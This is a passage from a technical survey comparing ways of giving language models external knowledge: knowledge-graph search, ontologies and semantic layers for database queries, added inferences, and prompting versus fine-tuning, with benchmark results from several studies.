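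With Think-on-Graph, ChatGPT's accuracy was 76.2% on WebQSP and 68.7% on GrailQA, compared with 62.2% and 28.1% when it reasoned in writing from memory. Both test question answering over Freebase, the graph ChatGPT was searching, so it had a good chance of finding the answers there. On CREAK's true-or-false claims, accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 91.2%. These comparisons show that a graph adds to what ChatGPT remembered, but not that it was better than an encyclopedia article with the same facts.

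### Supplying an ontology for database queries

Companies keep most of their facts in databases that are too large to fit in any prompt. A model can still answer questions about those facts by writing a query for the database to run. The prompt then contains a description of the data, and the question is whether an ontology describes the data better than the database's own list of tables and columns.

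In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) tested this with 43 questions about an insurance database. In one condition, GPT-4 wrote SQL queries from the definitions of 13 tables. In the other, it wrote queries in SPARQL, a language for graphs, from an ontology of the same data. The prompts were otherwise almost identical and included no examples. The table gives the percentage of runs with the right answer.

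| Questions | Table definitions | Ontology |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Simple, up to four tables | 25.5 | 71.1 |
| With calculations, up to four tables | 37.4 | 66.9 |
| Simple, more than four tables | 0 | 35.7 |
| With calculations, more than four tables | 0 | 38.5 |

People usually quote the overall result as a rise from 16% to 54%, but the types of error also changed. When writing SQL, GPT-4 invented columns, values and connections between tables. In SPARQL queries, it used only real classes and relations but sometimes followed a relation in the wrong direction or skipped a step.

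The two conditions contained different information. Somebody had written a mapping from the ontology to the tables, and a program used it to translate each SPARQL query into SQL. The mapping recorded, for example, which column holds the claim number that customers see. Without the mapping, GPT-4 had to guess this from the table definitions, and it chose the database's internal identifier. Sequeda and colleagues acknowledge that readers could call the result predictable for this reason. They worked for data.world, which sells knowledge-graph software.

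Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, made a fairer comparison by generating the SQL tables automatically from the ontology, with the same data and readable names. Their best model, small enough to run on a research institute's own computers, answered all 21 questions about an archive of brain scans with the ontology, but 57% of them with the SQL tables. However, they developed the ontology and the questions together, fixing whatever confused the models, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the model would answer new questions. The model might also have done better with SQL tables planned by a database designer.

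The same study suggests that the language model uses the ontology largely as documentation. Removing the ontology's comments and labels lowered accuracy by 19 points. Across eight versions of the ontology, accuracy ranged from 10% to 100%, and readable names and annotations mattered most. Unlike a reasoner, which ignores the names, a language model relies on them to connect the ontology with the question.

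Large ontologies bring back the problem of choosing what to include. The insurance test's ontology has 11 concepts, while a telecom company's ontology in *Using off-the-shelf LLMs to query enterprise data by progressively revealing ontologies* (Civili, Sherkhonov and Stirewalt, 2024) has about 500. Their system first gives the model a short plain-language description of the ontology, and the model picks the relevant names from it. A program then supplies the matching part of the ontology, and the model either writes the query or lists the concepts and links it still needs. Civili et al. report that most of the queries were good but give no accuracy figures.

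### The insurance questions with newer models

Without an ontology, newer models do much better than older ones. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) tested a GPT-5.6 model on 38 of the insurance questions, three times each. Given only the table definitions, the model answered correctly in 78 of 114 runs (68%). The scoring and question selection differ from 2023, but the improvement is far too large for those differences to explain all of it.

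Ai compared this with a system in which a program writes the SQL instead of the model. The program gives the model a list of concepts, measures and routes between them, then builds the query from what the model selects. This prevents some mistakes that are easy to miss. In the insurance database, one table links people to policies both as holders and as selling agents, and a code distinguishes the two roles. A query without the code runs without an error but returns the wrong people. Ai's system includes the code in the route, so the model can't leave it out.

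This system was right in 113 of 114 runs and declined to answer in the remaining one. The model that wrote its own SQL returned a wrong result 29 times with no sign of an error. Ai built the system while looking at these questions and excluded six other questions after seeing the outputs. With all 44 questions included, the system answered 38 correctly every time, compared with 22 for direct SQL. Ai cautions that the system had business knowledge that the other model lacked, so the result doesn't show how much the query-building program contributed.

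Commercial products of this kind are called "semantic layers". *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines a semantic layer as a formal mapping between business concepts and database tables. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) cites a test by dbt Labs, which makes a semantic layer. On a subset of the insurance questions, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 84.1% when it wrote SQL and 100% when it used the semantic layer. When it wrote SQL, the model worked with tables that people had already reorganized for analysis.

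### Graphs compared with plain text

Rumiantsau and Fokeev's own experiment used ordinary prose instead of an ontology. They gave three models 100 questions about a retail database, with or without a four-kilobyte document that explained, for instance, how to calculate each measure and whether "region" means the customer's or the store's. The document raised accuracy from 45.5–50.5% to 67.7–68.7%, and the models did not differ significantly. Both researchers work for Cube, another semantic-layer company, but their result suggests that much of the benefit comes from writing the definitions down in any form. They did not test whether putting the same definitions in a formal language would raise accuracy further.

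To answer questions about documents, a system can search for relevant passages, or it can first have a language model extract a graph from the documents and search that. The graph contains no facts beyond those in the documents, so it can help only by making connections easier to find, and the extraction may lose details.

Gao and Metaxas (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Edges*, conclude from their own experiments and two studies from 2025 that neither text search nor graph search is always better. Text search is usually enough for questions that need one or two links, because the relevant passages tend to mention the entities in the question. Graph search becomes useful from about three links, when no single passage connects the start of the chain to the end, but it is several times slower. They therefore recommend trying text search first and using the graph for longer chains or when the model's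 confidence in its answer is low.

Extracted graphs can split one topic across several entries. From one article about butterflies, an extraction program created separate entries for "butterfly", "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies", and a search that follows only explicit links can get stuck in one of them. Gao and Metaxas's system, INSES, also jumps to entries with similar embeddings, and this accounted for most of its advantage over other methods. The later version of Think-on-Graph retrieves text about the entities as well as following their links, according to *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025).

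Supplied knowledge can also lead a model to use the wrong method. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on 202 graph problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. Some were textbook problems, others came from a programming-practice site, and many combined several of these. Each had one version that named the graph problem and another that hid it in a story. The researchers then used a search program to choose notes about standard algorithms and added them to the prompt.

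When the models reasoned in words, the notes helped on textbook problems, whether the problem named the task or told a story. On practice-site problems, the notes helped when the task was named but hurt when the problem was told as a story. When the models wrote code, the notes lowered average accuracy and helped mainly on textbook problems that named the task. The researchers attribute this to stories leading the search program to the wrong algorithm, which the model then tries to use. The pattern resembles KAPING's, where irrelevant triples were worse than none, although these notes describe methods and contain no facts about the network.

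### Putting conclusions in the prompt

A reasoner can add its conclusions to the graph before it is searched. This would let KAPING find some facts that are otherwise too far from the entity in the question. If the graph contains the facts that Rex is a beagle and that beagles are dogs, a search for triples about Rex finds only the first. If the reasoner adds "Rex is a dog", the search can find that too. But each added triple also competes for one of the ten places in the prompt. When Baek and colleagues included triples from one step further away, the top-ranked triple contained the answer for 33% of WebQSP questions with Freebase, down from 40%.

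Fitch and Kurtz's system stores such conclusions in its database. If an experiment has a subject, the database also records that the subject belongs to the experiment, so a query can follow the relation in either direction without running a reasoner. The model benefits from simpler queries, although the conclusions never appear in its prompt.

In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024), a follow-up to the insurance study, Allemang and Sequeda added a program's inferences to the prompt. The program checks each query against the ontology. Suppose the ontology allows only policies to have a selling agent, and the model writes a query for the selling agent of a claim. The program detects the conflict and adds an explanation to the prompt, and the model tries again. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72%, with another 8% of questions marked "unknown" and 20% answered wrongly. Part of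 the improvement may come simply from having another try.

Adding short inferences to the prompt is probably not worthwhile for models that reason at length. The models in *ImplicitHop* always managed to combine two facts from the prompt, even with written reasoning turned off, and a model that can write out its steps doesn't need an added line such as "Rex is warm-blooded".

Conclusions that take a lot of calculation are harder for a model to work out in words. In the network problems, OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, solved 83.5% in words when the network had 10 points but only 20.2% when it had 10,000. When it could write a program to read the network from a file, it solved 49.5% at the larger size. Newer models would no doubt score higher, but working through thousands of links in words would still be slower than running a program, which takes seconds. An alternative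 to computing results in advance is therefore to let the model run a program when it needs to.

Napoli, Celesti and colleagues (2026), in *Typed-Centrality Grounding for Agentic GraphRAG*, supply results of this kind as facts. Their graph links people, places, phone calls and crimes from Greater Manchester crime records. A program calculates how central each entry is, for example by counting its links or how often it lies on the shortest path between others. It does so separately for each type of entry, so that links between people don't affect the ranking of postcodes. A Claude-based assistant was asked which postcode was the most important bridge in the crime network. It chose WA14 2SP using measures for the whole graph and M1 3EZ using the separate ones.

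The researchers consider the second answer correct, but they give only two examples and no independent way to check them. They also argue mathematically that separate measures give a clearer signal. If the scores in a graph of |V| entries add up to 1, their average is 1/|V|, which rises when the calculation covers fewer entries. This makes the scores larger but doesn't make it easier to tell which entry ranks first. The study shows that computed measures can change a model's answer, but it doesn't show how often they improve it.

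Gao and Metaxas explain why a program shouldn't store every plausible conclusion. If it permanently treated "butterflies" and "female butterflies" as the same, it could infer that all butterflies lay eggs. INSES makes such connections only for the question at hand, and the language model can reject them. Given true premises, a sound reasoner wouldn't make this mistake, but it also wouldn't connect the two entries unless somebody had written a rule for them.

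A direct test of current models would ask the same questions under three conditions: with the asserted facts alone, with a reasoner's conclusions added, and with an equal number of other true facts added instead. It would set no limit on how long the models reason. The questions should also vary in how long an inference they require, since that seems to determine whether the conclusions are worth including in the prompt.

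### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared the two ways of adding facts, using Wikipedia text instead of triples. They wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States after the models' training data ended. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No new facts | Text in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the text | Fine-tuned on ten paraphrases | Paraphrases and prompt |
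|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Prompting worked much better than fine-tuning, and fine-tuning the models first made the prompts less effective. GPT-4 had written the questions from the same passages that the search program could retrieve, which favours prompting. Training on paraphrases helped, as Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments suggest it would.

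Richer training text has since narrowed the gap. After training on EntiGraph text, Llama 3 answered questions from memory nearly as well as the original model did when it could look up passages. Combining the training with lookup worked slightly better than lookup alone, so training no longer interfered with the model's use of the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues likewise improved fine-tuning by training on conclusions that a model had drawn from facts in its prompt.

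Adding triples to a prompt can slow a model considerably, and the delay recurs with every question. In Baek and colleagues' tests, 10 triples nearly doubled the time that one model, OPT, took to answer, and 30 nearly quadrupled it.

A prompt also changes the model's working state for one answer only, and it leaves the weights unchanged. If someone had asked GPT-3 about Alex Chilton again without the triples, it would have used the same weights that produced the answer about a car accident.
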